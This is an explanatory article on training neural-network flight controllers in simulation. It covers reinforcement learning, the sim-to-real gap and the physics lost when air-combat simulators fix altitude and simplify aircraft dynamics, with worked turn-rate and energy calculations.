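# Constant-altitude simulators and the sim-to-real gap in learned flight control

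## What is learned flight control, and why is it trained in simulation?

Learned flight control means flying an aircraft with a controller trained by machine learning, usually a neural network. A conventional autopilot follows control laws that engineers derive from a mathematical model of the aircraft and then tune. A neural network controller starts with arbitrary weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the network flies well. Researchers have trained such networks to hold an altitude, to race small drones against human champions and to manoeuvre fighters in simulated air combat. Most of the training takes place in simulators, so what a network learns depends on which parts of flight the simulator includes.

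### How a policy learns

Researchers call the trained function a policy. At each step it receives an observation, such as the aircraft's speed and attitude and the distance to another aircraft, and returns an action, which can be as basic as an elevator deflection or as broad as "turn to this heading". The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe as working out what to do without explicit instruction. The policy acts, its environment moves to a new state, and the policy receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was.

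People choose the reward, and much of the skill in training lies in that choice. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, trained one network to move the control surfaces of a simulated F-16. The network earned a bonus for every step in which the aircraft neither crashed nor became unstable, and it lost reward for errors in pitch and roll and for large control movements. The penalty for large movements was meant to keep the controls smooth.

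Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. If γ is 0.99 and the policy outputs an action ten times a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 37 percent of its value, and a reward a minute away keeps about 0.2 percent. A manoeuvre whose benefit comes only after a minute therefore adds almost nothing to the return.

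Most of the air-combat work below uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The policy flies a batch of episodes, each running from the start to a crash, a win or a time limit. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if the return was lower. It also limits the size of each change to the policy, because a batch of flights provides little information about a policy very different from the one that flew them.

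Combat adds a difficulty because the environment includes an opponent. A policy that trains only against a fixed script learns to beat that script. Self-play replaces the script with copies or earlier versions of the policy. Chai and colleagues stored each generation's strategy in a pool and trained the next generation against the whole pool. Keeping the old strategies matters because two policies that adapt only to each other's latest behavior can cycle through the same strategies. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) call this problem cyclic overfitting in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

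### Why the learning happens in simulation

Learning to fly by trial and error takes a lot of practice. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima et al., 2026) describes a fixed-wing aircraft simulator that runs thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor. An altitude-holding policy trained in it for 150 million steps in under five minutes. At 10 milliseconds per step, that is about 17 days of continuous flying to learn one of the simplest tasks in aviation.

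Other simulators are slower. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained a two-against-two combat policy in a simulator developed by a Brazilian Air Force institute, and 500,000 steps took nearly seven hours. The tasks and software differ too much for a direct comparison, but the large difference in speed helps explain the appeal of light simulators.

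A policy also flies badly early in training, and in simulation it can crash without damaging anything. In the altitude task of El Hariry and colleagues, an episode ends when the aircraft hits the ground or stalls, and the next one begins. Real flights cannot be reset this way, and Dantas and colleagues point out that the data they yield are scarce, expensive and, in defence, often classified. *Physical AI* (2026) compares the two sources of data for robots in general. Simulation supplies millions of episodes with exact labels, while a recorded real trajectory reflects the machine's true friction, flexing and delay, including effects that nobody has modelled.

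Some learned flight policies are not meant to fly real aircraft. Gorton and colleagues surveyed the field with a focus on pilot training, where the policy flies the simulated opponents that trainees face. Selmonaj and colleagues want to use simulation to explore defence scenarios cheaply and safely. El Hariry and colleagues, citing a 2024 review, report that most learned controllers for fixed-wing aircraft are never flown outside simulation.

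### Forces, banking and stall

Four forces act on an aircraft in flight. Thrust pushes it forward and drag resists the motion. Weight pulls it down, and the wings produce lift at right angles to the flight path. In steady level flight, lift balances weight and thrust balances drag.

Lift depends on speed and on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a pilot handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the main relations. Doubling the speed at the same angle of attack quadruples the lift, so a slow aircraft must hold its nose high to maintain altitude. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a critical value, about 16 to 20 degrees depending on the design. Beyond that angle the aircraft stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops sharply. A stall can happen at any speed.

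An aircraft turns by banking, which tilts its lift so that part of it pulls the aircraft into the turn. Less lift then points upward, so to hold altitude, the pilot must increase the total lift by raising the angle of attack. The ratio of lift to weight is the load factor, which the pilot feels as "g". A level turn takes 2 g at 60 degrees of bank and 5.76 g at 80 degrees.

Extra lift adds drag, which slows the aircraft unless the engine provides enough thrust to compensate. It also raises the stall speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight will stall at 100 knots under 4 g. A pilot who is free to descend can also maintain speed by losing height.

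### The ladder of aircraft models

A simulator's equations determine how much of this it contains. Aircraft models range from simple to detailed, and the more detailed ones track more state variables, the quantities that the simulator updates at each time step.

| Model | State variables | Typical commands | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic, in a plane | Two position coordinates, heading, speed | Heading, speed | Altitude and all forces |
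| Point-mass (three degrees of freedom) | Three position coordinates, speed, heading, climb angle | Thrust, lift or load factor, bank | Rotation of the airframe |
| Six degrees of freedom | Position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, three numbers each; often engine power and control-surface positions too | Throttle, aileron, elevator, rudder | The real flight-control software |
| Six degrees of freedom with real software or hardware in the loop | As above, plus the internal state of the flight computer | The real aircraft's own command interface | Real air, real sensor errors |

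The kinematic model treats the aircraft as a point moving across a map. Selmonaj and colleagues describe theirs as a first-order simulation that accounts only for speed and direction, usually in steps of 0.1 seconds. A point-mass model adds the four forces, so climbing reduces speed and turning hard increases drag, but it still doesn't model how the aircraft rotates. Chai and colleagues note that in earlier combat studies with three degrees of freedom, the velocity always lines up with the nose, which leaves out angle of attack and sideslip (air meeting the aircraft from one side).

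A six-degree-of-freedom model treats the aircraft as a rigid body that moves along three axes and rotates about them. In this model, rolling into a turn and moving an aileron both take time. Learning is also harder, so many researchers split the task in two. In the system of Chai and colleagues, a combat policy picks a target pitch and roll, and a faster network, the inner-loop controller, moves the control surfaces to reach them.

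The most realistic simulations keep the simulated aircraft but replace the modelled autopilot with the real one. In a software-in-the-loop test, the actual flight code runs on an ordinary computer. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, it runs on the actual flight computer, which receives simulated sensor signals. Using the real autopilot matters because real controllers contain features that a model can miss. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists hidden filters, rate limits and protective logic, often in closed vendor firmware that general simulators omit.

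JSBSim, an open-source flight-dynamics library common in air-combat research, simulates flight in six degrees of freedom. It computes the forces and moments on an aircraft from a description of it, then steps its motion forward in time. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to simulate F-16 and A-4 fighters in three dimensions at 100 steps a second. JSBSim can also model an aircraft's control system, but such a model only approximates the actual flight code.

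Simulators with the same number of degrees of freedom can still model different physical effects. El Hariry and colleagues simulated the same aircraft flying hands off from a height of one metre in their own simulator and in JSBSim, both of which have six degrees of freedom. With ground effect (the extra lift and lower drag close to the surface) switched off, the two airspeed records had a correlation of 0.9999. When ground effect was switched on in their simulator only, the correlation fell to 0.948.

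A simulator can hold altitude constant whether its flight dynamics are simple or detailed, though studies often fix the altitude and simplify the dynamics together. Selmonaj and colleagues do both, modeling aircraft as kinematic points in a plane. Dantas and colleagues fix only the altitude. Their F-16 models stay at 25,000 feet while an underlying flight model tracks the heading and airspeed that the policy commands. Both are constant-altitude simulators, and a policy that commands heading and speed could plug into either. However, the kinematic point changes heading at a rate its designers set, whereas the flight model has to compute the turn from the aircraft's dynamics. Dantas and colleagues write that their planar engagement does not yet support claims of three-dimensional autonomy.

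### The sim-to-real gap and its four sources

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator it was trained in and how it performs on the real aircraft. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and write it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J_sim(π) and J_real(π) are the policy π's expected returns in simulation and in the real world. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the mismatch between the simulator and the real world, regardless of the policy.

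A policy trained in a crude simulator may transfer well to a real aircraft if it tolerates the simulator's errors or if those errors don't affect the task. Training in a good simulator may still produce a policy that fails, because the policy can score well in training by exploiting a small flaw in the model. Errors also grow in closed-loop flight, because an early error puts the aircraft in a state that training never covered, which makes the policy's next action worse.

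For learned flight, and air combat in particular, the mismatch has four main sources.

Some errors in a simulator's aircraft dynamics are parametric, such as a wrong mass or drag value, and correcting the value removes them. Others are structural, such as the absence of altitude, and no change to the existing parameters will fix them. To find both kinds, *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the real machine and comparing the responses.

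A simulator can give the policy perfect information about the world with no delay. El Hariry and colleagues started with a policy that followed bank commands with an error of 2.0 degrees under these conditions, then degraded the conditions one at a time, still in simulation. Sensor noise made no difference to the larger of their two aircraft, but a sensor delay of 80 milliseconds raised its error to 20.6 degrees, and a command delay of 100 milliseconds raised it to 21.7. Their smaller aircraft, an electric remote-controlled type, tolerated moderate delays and reached an error of about 10 to 12 degrees at the worst settings, so a delay that is tolerable for one airframe may severely degrade control of another.

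Simulated opponents follow scripts or earlier policies. Dantas and colleagues warn that a policy trained against opponents that never adapt may overfit to their predictable behaviour. Simulators also reduce weapons to a few numbers. In the simulator of Selmonaj and colleagues, for example, a cannon is modelled as a cone, and a target inside it is destroyed with a fixed probability.

The simulated task may not match the real one, because its designers choose where episodes begin, where the map ends and what earns reward. In the study by Dantas and colleagues, episodes start head-on and stop as soon as any one aircraft is lost. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards often rely on exact information that no real sensor provides.

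These sources of failure are hard to tell apart because a failed flight looks much the same whichever one caused it. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned controller that struggled against a real moving target, either because the controller had transferred badly or because the aircraft's perception was too weak. When the researchers replaced the target with a virtual one, the policy intercepted it and flew much as it had in simulation, which ruled out poor transfer as the cause.

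The same flights also exposed a mismatch between the training task and real flight. Training episodes ended when the aircraft reached the target, but the real flights continued. On three of six runs at a stationary virtual target, the aircraft flew through the point and then manoeuvred aggressively to bring it back into view.

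## What does a constant-altitude combat simulator compute, and why do researchers use one?

A constant-altitude simulator computes where each aircraft is on a map, which way it points and how fast it moves. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such simulator to train teams of simulated fighters to coordinate in close-range combat. Selmonaj and colleagues described it at greater length in 2025.

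### One time step

At each step, a policy receives its aircraft's map position, speed, heading and remaining ammunition, along with the distance and angles to the nearest opponent and the nearest teammate. None of these values describes height, and all of them are exact under the assumption of perfect information.

The policy chooses one of 13 heading changes, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right in 15-degree steps, and one of nine speed settings. It also chooses whether to fire a cannon and, in one of the two aircraft types, whether to fire a rocket.

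The simulator then moves everything forward by one step of 0.1 seconds. Suppose that an aircraft flies north at 600 knots, about 309 metres per second, and the policy asks for a turn of 45 degrees to the right. The aircraft can turn by at most 5 degrees per second, so after one step its heading has changed by no more than half a degree and it has moved about 31 metres. The full turn takes at least nine seconds, or 90 steps, and the policy can change its mind at any point. On a flat map, the position update would be:

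x ← x + v · Δt · sin ψ
y ← y + v · Δt · cos ψ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step, and ψ is the heading measured from north. The actual simulator moves aircraft along the curved surface of a standard Earth model, so paths stay plausible on large maps.

Every other property of the aircraft comes from a short table of limits:

| Limit | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Turn rate | 0 to 5 degrees per second | 0 to 3.5 degrees per second |
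| Speed | 100 to 900 knots | 100 to 600 knots |
| Cannon cone | Up to 10 degrees, 2 km | Up to 7 degrees, 4.5 km |
| Chance of destroying a target in the cone | 70 percent | 85 percent |

The first type is based on the Rafale, a French fighter, and the second is a modified version of the first, added so that teams would contain different aircraft. Only the first type carries rockets. A rocket always destroys an aircraft if it gets within about 10 metres.

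The table sets turn rate and speed separately, so the same turn-rate limit applies at 100 knots and at 900, and an aircraft loses no energy in a hard turn. A half-circle at the first type's limit takes 36 seconds. At 900 knots the aircraft flies nearly 17 km in that time, more than half the width of the 30 km square map used to train individual aircraft.

Touching the edge of the map destroys the aircraft and brings the largest penalty, 5 points. Destroying an opponent earns at most 2 points, so a policy that destroys two opponents and then flies off the map ends with a negative score.

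### An even simpler simulator

Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, simulated one-on-one combat with just four update equations, which they adapted from earlier work that includes a 2010 study by McGrew and colleagues:

ψ ← ψ + a₁ · 10°
v ← v + a₂ · 0.1, kept between 4 and 8 metres per second
x ← x + v · cos ψ
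y ← y + v · sin ψ

The policy outputs a₁ and a₂, each −1, 0 or 1, so it has nine possible actions. The variable ψ is labeled the bank angle, but the equations use it as a heading. The last two equations contain no time step, so each update amounts to one second of flight.

Tasbas and colleagues open their paper with the F-35 and F-16, but their simulated aircraft fly at the speed of a runner or a cyclist. The aircraft can reverse direction in 18 updates and need 40 to go from their lowest speed to their highest. The researchers chose such a simple model because training takes a lot of practice. They assume that well-tuned inner-loop controllers already exist, so the aircraft follows each command exactly.

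To study sensing, they added random errors to the opponent's position and heading before passing them to the policy, then tested whether giving it several consecutive observations at once helped. With small position errors, the extra observations made no difference. At a noise setting of 20, the best score rose from 44 with one observation to 70 with eight, and at a setting of 40 it rose from 19 to 45. They also trained policies by self-play, against a frozen copy that they updated periodically, and these did better under noise than policies trained without self-play.

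The noise study required training on 24 combinations of six noise levels and four numbers of observations. Experiments on that scale are practical because a simulator with four equations takes little compute. This simulator models sensor error realistically but flight only crudely.

### The case for leaving out altitude

Selmonaj and colleagues justify keeping altitude constant partly by the computation it saves. In 2023 they called low latency crucial for deep reinforcement learning and presented their simulator as a lightweight platform for that reason. Their published code, *hhmarl 2D*, defaults to 10,000 training epochs with batches of 2,000 steps. If each epoch collects one new batch, a training stage takes 20 million steps, or about 23 days of simulated flight at 0.1 seconds per step. The recommended procedure has seven such stages before the training of a team commander begins. The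 developers trained on an Intel laptop processor and found that using a graphics card made training slower.

This argument has weakened since 2023. El Hariry and colleagues trained a policy in minutes using a simulator that models six degrees of freedom. Their task involved a single aircraft and no opponent, but it shows that detailed flight dynamics need not be slow to compute.

A plane is also easier to analyse. In one training stage, Selmonaj and colleagues use scripted opponents that must decide whether to turn left or right towards a target. Let A be the opponent's position, B a point directly ahead of it and C the target. The sign of one expression settles the question:

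(Bx − Ax)(Cy − Ay) − (By − Ay)(Cx − Ax)

The sign of the result shows which side the target is on. In three dimensions, the script would also have to decide how far to bank and whether to climb. A constant-altitude engagement is also simpler to draw, because all of it fits on a single map.

The paper mainly studies coordination. A commander policy tells each aircraft which opponent to attack or whether to escape, and lower-level policies fly the aircraft. The paper compares 16 versions of the commander in three-against-three combat and tests the best one in engagements of up to 15 aircraft a side. These experiments concern who attacks whom and when, which depends partly on distances and angles in the horizontal plane that the simulator includes.

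Their claims for the simulator go further than that. In the 2025 paper they write that a two-dimensional model "still retains the fundamental characteristics of air combat scenarios" and that theirs "realistically captures agent interactions and maneuvering behavior". They test neither statement. All their experiments run in the same simulator, so the results can show that one policy beats another under its rules, but not that the ranking would hold in a model with altitude.

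The claim about manoeuvring is harder to accept. Gorton and colleagues describe dogfighting as a three-dimensional geometrical problem, and the first principle they list for it is balancing airspeed and altitude. They describe combat beyond visual range as generally less acrobatic and more strategic. A fixed altitude should therefore distort manoeuvring less in the long-range engagements of Dantas and colleagues than in the close-range ones of Selmonaj and colleagues.

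The Swiss group treated its constant-altitude simulator as an intermediate step. In 2023 the group planned to switch to three-dimensional aircraft models for "a more realistic environment and accurate aircraft dynamics". In May 2025 it was building a simulator on JSBSim, and by October it had published *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which uses that simulator.

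### Where the planar model came from

Mathematicians studied pursuit in two dimensions decades before anyone trained a neural network to do it. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography on the mathematics history site MacTutor, Isaacs took up the subject at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, where people were discussing how a missile should chase an aircraft. Every proposed scheme failed against some evasive move, and Isaacs concluded that nobody could work out the best pursuit without also working out the best evasion. He wrote a report titled *Games of Pursuit* in 1951.

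His most famous example is the homicidal chauffeur, in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian. The car is faster but cannot turn sharply, while the pedestrian can change direction at will. Antony Merz studied this game in detail at Stanford with US Air Force funding and published the work as *The Homicidal Chauffeur* (Merz, 1971). In a variation, the two-car game, both players have a minimum turning radius, which makes them more like a pair of aircraft.

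Merz, in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, solved the case in which both cars have the same constant speed and the same turning radius. The pursuer wins by coming within a set distance of the evader. The only things that matter are the evader's position relative to the pursuer, x and y, and the angle θ between their directions of travel. With speed and maximum turn rate both set to 1, the game follows three equations:

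ẋ = −σ₁y + sin θ
ẏ = −1 + σ₁x + cos θ
θ̇ = −σ₁ + σ₂

The dots denote rates of change, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the turn rates that the pursuer and the evader choose, between −1 and 1. Merz found that each player should turn as hard as possible, except in some situations where they should go straight. He also computed the barrier, a surface between the starting positions where the pursuer can force a capture and those where the evader can always escape. If the two cars start parallel and too far apart for a capture, the evader can escape forever by copying the pursuer's every move.

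Keeping the fight in a horizontal plane makes such a solution manageable. A grid with 100 values for each of three variables has a million points. Two point-mass aircraft that can climb and change speed need nine variables, even without counting the fight's position on the map and overall heading, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 10¹⁸ points.

Others soon applied the idea to air combat. Baron, Kleinman and Serbin (1972) studied planar combat in *A study of the Markov game approach to tactical maneuvering problems*, a report for NASA. In *Role determination in an aerial dogfight*, Olsder and Breakwell gave each aircraft a constant speed, a maximum turn rate and a lethal range. An aircraft wins when its opponent is directly ahead and within that range. Their program sorted starting positions by outcome. Their rules closely resemble the Swiss table of limits, except that the opponent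 must be on a line directly ahead rather than within a cone.

There is also a physical argument for treating short stretches of combat as planar, though it doesn't justify holding altitude constant. At each moment, the relative position and relative velocity of two aircraft define a plane, and both pilots turn most effectively by pulling within it. But that plane is seldom horizontal, and it twists as the fight goes on.

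Researchers still use Merz's game to test numerical methods because its solution is known. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), a paper on computing which states lead to capture, includes it for that purpose.

### How common planar training is

Gorton and colleagues sorted the literature into 24 groups of related studies and recorded whether the aircraft in each moved in two dimensions or three. By a count of their table, nine groups used only two dimensions, 14 used only three and one used both. Using only two dimensions was more common when several aircraft learned together (five of eight groups) than when a single aircraft learned (four of 16). That fits the Swiss group's reasoning, since each added aircraft makes the learning problem larger and gives researchers a reason to simplify elsewhere.

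The count understates how much researchers simplify. Gorton and colleagues list both a study with a three-degree-of-freedom aircraft and the six-degree-of-freedom study of Chai and colleagues as three-dimensional. Some planar studies, however, used detailed software. One group that worked partly in JSBSim is listed as two-dimensional, and two others restricted their aircraft to a plane inside NGTS, a simulation system owned by the US government.

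Fifteen of the 24 groups built their own simulator for at least part of their work, and no more than three groups used the same one. Gorton and colleagues see advantages in building one, such as precise control over how the aircraft move and freedom to change the scenario. But using different simulators makes results hard to compare. Dantas and colleagues could not compare their policies with earlier long-range ones, because those ran in different and mostly closed simulators.

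Most of the surveyed work is meant for pilot training, so the policy has to move from the simulator where it learned to the one the military uses. According to Gorton and colleagues, the military's simulator must supply the observations the policy relies on and accept its actions in the right format, and the training simulator's flight model must capture the dynamics that matter to the pilot. They add that researchers still prefer lightweight simulators for learning.

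Planar policies meet the first condition fairly easily, since any flight simulator can report positions and headings, and an autopilot can follow a commanded heading and speed. The second condition is harder to meet because a policy that doesn't observe altitude cannot detect when a human trainee climbs or dives, and someone has to write a separate rule for how high the policy's aircraft should fly.

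### Planar training in 2026

Researchers still publish planar work. The constant-altitude study by Dantas and colleagues appeared in November 2026 in a summary of a doctoral thesis. Their policy holds each heading and speed command for about five seconds. They list three-dimensional engagements as future work, as the Swiss group did three years earlier.

Other work from 2026 includes altitude from the start. In *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for long-range combat, a policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and a separate flight controller carries them out. One command can change altitude by up to 80 metres. The policy has the same kind of job as in the Swiss simulator, except that it also controls altitude. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) presents policies that learn with a six-degree-of-freedom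 F-16 in JSBSim, observe its altitude and lose reward if they crash.

These papers are too few to show what share of the field still trains at constant altitude. They do show that researchers can now simulate altitude changes and still train a policy that gives broad commands and leaves the detailed flying to a controller.

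## Which physics is lost when altitude is fixed and the dynamics are simplified?

A constant-altitude simulator can simplify the physics in two separate ways. Fixing the altitude stops an aircraft from exchanging height for speed, which mostly reduces its options. Replacing the forces on the aircraft with a speed and a heading removes the limits on turning and the energy it uses, which mostly makes the simulated aircraft more capable than a real one. Dantas and colleagues make only the first simplification, while Selmonaj and colleagues make both.

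### How quickly an aircraft can turn in level flight

In a level turn at constant speed, the vertical part of the lift balances the weight, and the horizontal part bends the flight path into a circle. With lift L, weight W, bank angle φ, speed V, radius R and gravitational acceleration g:

L cos φ = W
L sin φ = (W/g) · V²/R

The first equation gives the load factor, n = L/W = 1/cos φ. Squaring both equations and adding them eliminates the bank angle and leaves n² = 1 + (V²/gR)². Solving for R gives the radius, and dividing the speed by the radius gives the turn rate ω:

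R = V² / (g√(n² − 1))
ω = g√(n² − 1) / V

The derivation follows the USAF Test Pilot School's *Performance Flight Test Phase, Chapter 9, Energy* (1991). Weight cancels out, so an airliner and a fighter at the same speed and load factor turn identically. A fighter turns better because it can reach a higher load factor and hold it for longer.

In a level turn at 250 metres per second and 5 g, an aircraft banks at 78.5 degrees and turns at 11.0 degrees per second on a radius of 1,300 metres. Halving the speed at the same load factor would double the turn rate and cut the radius to a quarter.

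A wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of its speed, so a slow aircraft stalls before it reaches a high load factor. Corner speed is the lowest speed at which the aircraft can reach its maximum load factor. Below corner speed, stall limits the turn, and the turn rate drops as the aircraft slows. Above it, the airframe's strength or the pilot's tolerance for g-forces limits the load factor, and the turn rate drops as the aircraft speeds up.

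Turn rate peaks at corner speed. For an F-15C fighter at 10,000 feet, the USAF Test Pilot School puts that speed at Mach 0.55, about 181 metres per second, where the aircraft pulls 7.33 g and turns at roughly 23 degrees per second. Its smallest sustained turn radius, 2,200 feet, occurs at Mach 0.34.

### What a hard turn costs

An aircraft stores mechanical energy as height and as speed. Dividing the total by the weight gives the energy height, a length:

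hₑ = h + V²/(2g)

The second term is the height the aircraft would gain if it converted all its speed into a climb without losses. At 250 metres per second, this is about 3,190 metres.

Energy height changes when thrust T and drag D are out of balance. For an aircraft climbing at angle γ, the forces along the flight path give:

T − D − W sin γ = (W/g) · dV/dt

Multiplying by V/W, and using the fact that V sin γ is the rate of climb dh/dt, gives the specific excess power Pₛ:

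Pₛ = (T − D)V/W = dh/dt + (V/g) · dV/dt

The right-hand side is the rate of change of energy height. An aircraft can climb, accelerate or do both when Pₛ is positive, but must lose height or speed when Pₛ is negative.

A hard turn lowers Pₛ because the drag from producing lift grows with the square of the lift. At a given speed and height, a 5 g turn creates 25 times as much of this drag as straight flight. At its corner speed, the F-15C in the test pilots' text loses more than 2,000 feet (610 metres) of energy height per second. According to the text, the pilot can either lose speed at constant height or lose height at constant speed.

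At 181 metres per second, even a vertical dive loses only 181 metres of height per second. That is too little to maintain speed in the turn, so the aircraft must also slow down. In level flight it would initially lose about 33 metres per second of speed each second and soon fall below corner speed. The highest turn rate this F-15C can hold without losing speed or height is 13.0 degrees per second, at Mach 0.87.

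Edward Rutowski developed the energy approach in the 1950s to find the fastest way to climb. Boyd (1965) applied it to combat in *Energy-Maneuverability Theory*, a US Air Force report, and tied manoeuvrability to an aircraft's energy and how fast it can change that energy. The report relies on two kinds of diagram. One plots load factor against speed to show how hard an aircraft can turn at a given instant. The other, which Boyd calls the most valuable, plots altitude against Mach number to show what the aircraft can sustain. A simulator with fixed altitude keeps only one horizontal line of the second diagram.

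### Fixed altitude: no exchange between height and speed

Suppose that the aircraft flying at 250 metres per second climbs 1,000 metres and loses no energy on the way. Its speed accounts for 3,190 metres of energy height, and the climb uses up 1,000 of them, so the aircraft slows to about 207 metres per second. Its turning improves if it holds the same load factor:

| | Before the climb | After the climb |
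|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 m/s | 207 m/s |
| Turn rate at 5 g | 11.0 degrees per second | 13.3 degrees per second |
| Turn radius at 5 g | 1,300 m | 890 m |

An aircraft that slows down by climbing stores its kinetic energy as height and can dive to recover the speed. In a constant-altitude simulator, it can still slow down, for instance by reducing thrust, but it loses that energy to drag.

The example leaves out the time needed to climb and the lift needed to turn. Climbing 1,000 metres at an angle of 30 degrees takes nearly nine seconds at these speeds, while the better turn rate saves less than three seconds on a half-circle. Trading speed for height therefore helps mainly when the aircraft climbs and turns at the same time. The wings must also be able to produce 5 g at the lower speed and in thinner air. The F-15C could do so at these heights, since its figures at corner speed imply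 a lift limit well above 5 g at 207 metres per second.

Trading altitude for speed, or speed for altitude, takes time and loses energy, though simple energy calculations treat it as instant and lossless. The USAF Test Pilot School calls that approximation "rather crude". For one supersonic aircraft, the ideal path to 65,000 feet and Mach 1 took 277 seconds when constant-energy dives and climbs were assumed to be instant. When the model included the time they take, the fastest path took 322 seconds.

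Even so, diving can save a good deal of time. The same text compares two ways for an F-104G to reach 35,000 feet and Mach 2. Climbing to that height below the speed of sound and then accelerating in level flight took 251 seconds. The ideal path, which includes a dive to pass through the speed of sound, took about 194 seconds. The time saved is an upper estimate because the ideal path again treats the dive as instantaneous.

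How much height an aircraft can gain by giving up speed depends heavily on how fast it flies. The aircraft modelled by Tasbas and colleagues fly at 4 to 8 metres per second, a range equivalent to only about 2.4 metres of height. Leaving out altitude therefore removes little of that model's energy physics, but for a fighter it removes kilometres of usable height.

### Fixed altitude: no help or hindrance from gravity

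In a level turn, gravity acts at right angles to the turn and never tightens it. In a loop, gravity pulls towards the centre of the circle at the top and away from it at the bottom. The turn rate in a vertical turn is:

ω = g(n − cos θ)/V

Here θ is the angle between straight up and the direction of the lift. At the bottom of a loop the lift points up, so cos θ is 1 and the aircraft turns as if it had one g less. At the top the lift points down, cos θ is −1, and the aircraft gains one g. For an aircraft pulling 5 g at 200 metres per second:

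| Position | Turn rate | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a loop | 16.9 degrees per second | 680 m |
| Level turn | 13.8 degrees per second | 830 m |
| Bottom of a loop | 11.2 degrees per second | 1,020 m |

A full loop at constant speed takes 26.1 seconds, exactly as long as a full level circle at 5 g, because the time gained near the top is lost near the bottom. The aircraft benefits by doing the important part of the turn near the top. The benefit is larger in a real loop, where the aircraft is slowest at the top and the lower speed further raises its turn rate.

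A pilot does not need a full loop to use gravity. The USAF Test Pilot School gives a more general formula for an aircraft whose path is momentarily level but whose bank angle can take any value. It replaces √(n² − 1) in the turn equations with:

√(n² + 1 − 2n cos φ)

At the bank angle for a level turn, cos φ equals 1/n, and the expression reduces to the earlier one. At 200 metres per second and 5 g, the flight path bends at 13.8 degrees per second in a level turn. If the pilot banks to 120 degrees at the same speed and load factor and lets the nose fall, the rate rises to 15.6 degrees per second, though part of the bending is downwards and does not change the heading. A constant-altitude simulator allows only the level-turn rate.

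### Fixed altitude: air, ground and lines of sight

In the standard atmosphere, air density at 25,000 feet is about 45 percent of its sea-level value. An aircraft there must fly about 49 percent faster to produce the same lift, so corner speed rises by that proportion and the best turn rate drops by about a third. Jet engines also produce less thrust in thin air. An F-16 in the simulator of Dantas and colleagues has the lift and thrust that its flight model provides at 25,000 feet, and it cannot descend to turn faster.

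A constant-altitude simulator also leaves out the ground. Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, simulate F-16s in three dimensions and count an aircraft as crashed when it drops below 10 metres. Their scripted opponent starts to climb whenever it is below 1,000 metres. That margin is reasonable, because an aircraft diving vertically at 200 metres per second and pulling 5 g needs about 910 metres to level out, even if it does not speed up. An aircraft therefore cannot safely use all of its potential energy, and the amount it must keep in reserve grows with the steepness and speed of the dive.

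The third loss is the vertical part of the geometry that determines who can see or aim at whom. The direction to an opponent takes two angles to describe in three dimensions, but only one when altitude is fixed. The policy in *TempFuser* (Seong and Shim, 2023) receives both a horizontal angle and an elevation angle. An opponent one kilometre away and 300 metres higher is about 17 degrees above the horizontal. An aircraft flying level on a heading directly towards it would have it outside the 10-degree cannon cone that Selmonaj and colleagues give their first aircraft type. In their simulator, which has no vertical separation, the same opponent would be in the centre of the cone.

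If the cone reaches 10 degrees to either side of the nose, it covers 5.6 percent of all directions in two dimensions but only 0.76 percent in three. Lining up an aircraft is therefore easier on a flat map, and staying out of the cone is harder. These percentages are not hit probabilities, because opponents do not appear in random directions.

### Simplified dynamics: which equations disappear

The point-mass model that Han and colleagues set out makes it possible to see what each simplification deletes. With γ for the climb angle, ψ for the heading and nₓ for thrust minus drag, divided by weight, its equations of motion are:

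dV/dt = g(nₓ − sin γ)
dγ/dt = g(n cos φ − cos γ)/V
dψ/dt = g n sin φ / (V cos γ)

Fixing the altitude holds γ at zero. The second equation then becomes n cos φ = 1, the condition for a level turn, and the third gives a turn rate of g√(n² − 1)/V. The first equation simplifies to dV/dt = g nₓ, so an aircraft that turns hard still slows down if its drag exceeds its thrust.

A kinematic model also removes the first equation and replaces the third with a turn rate that the designers choose. The model therefore omits four physical effects.

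Stall is one of the effects lost, because the kinematic aircraft has no angle of attack. Selmonaj and colleagues begin training against opponents that hover over a fixed point, which no conventional fighter can do in level flight. This stage only teaches the agent to approach a target, and later opponents move, but the simulator could not run it if it modelled lift.

The simplified dynamics also omit the drag caused by turning and the limit on thrust. A real aircraft needs thrust both to accelerate and to overcome that drag. Without these two terms, speed and turning can be chosen independently, which removes the pilot's central problem of deciding how much speed to give up in a turn.

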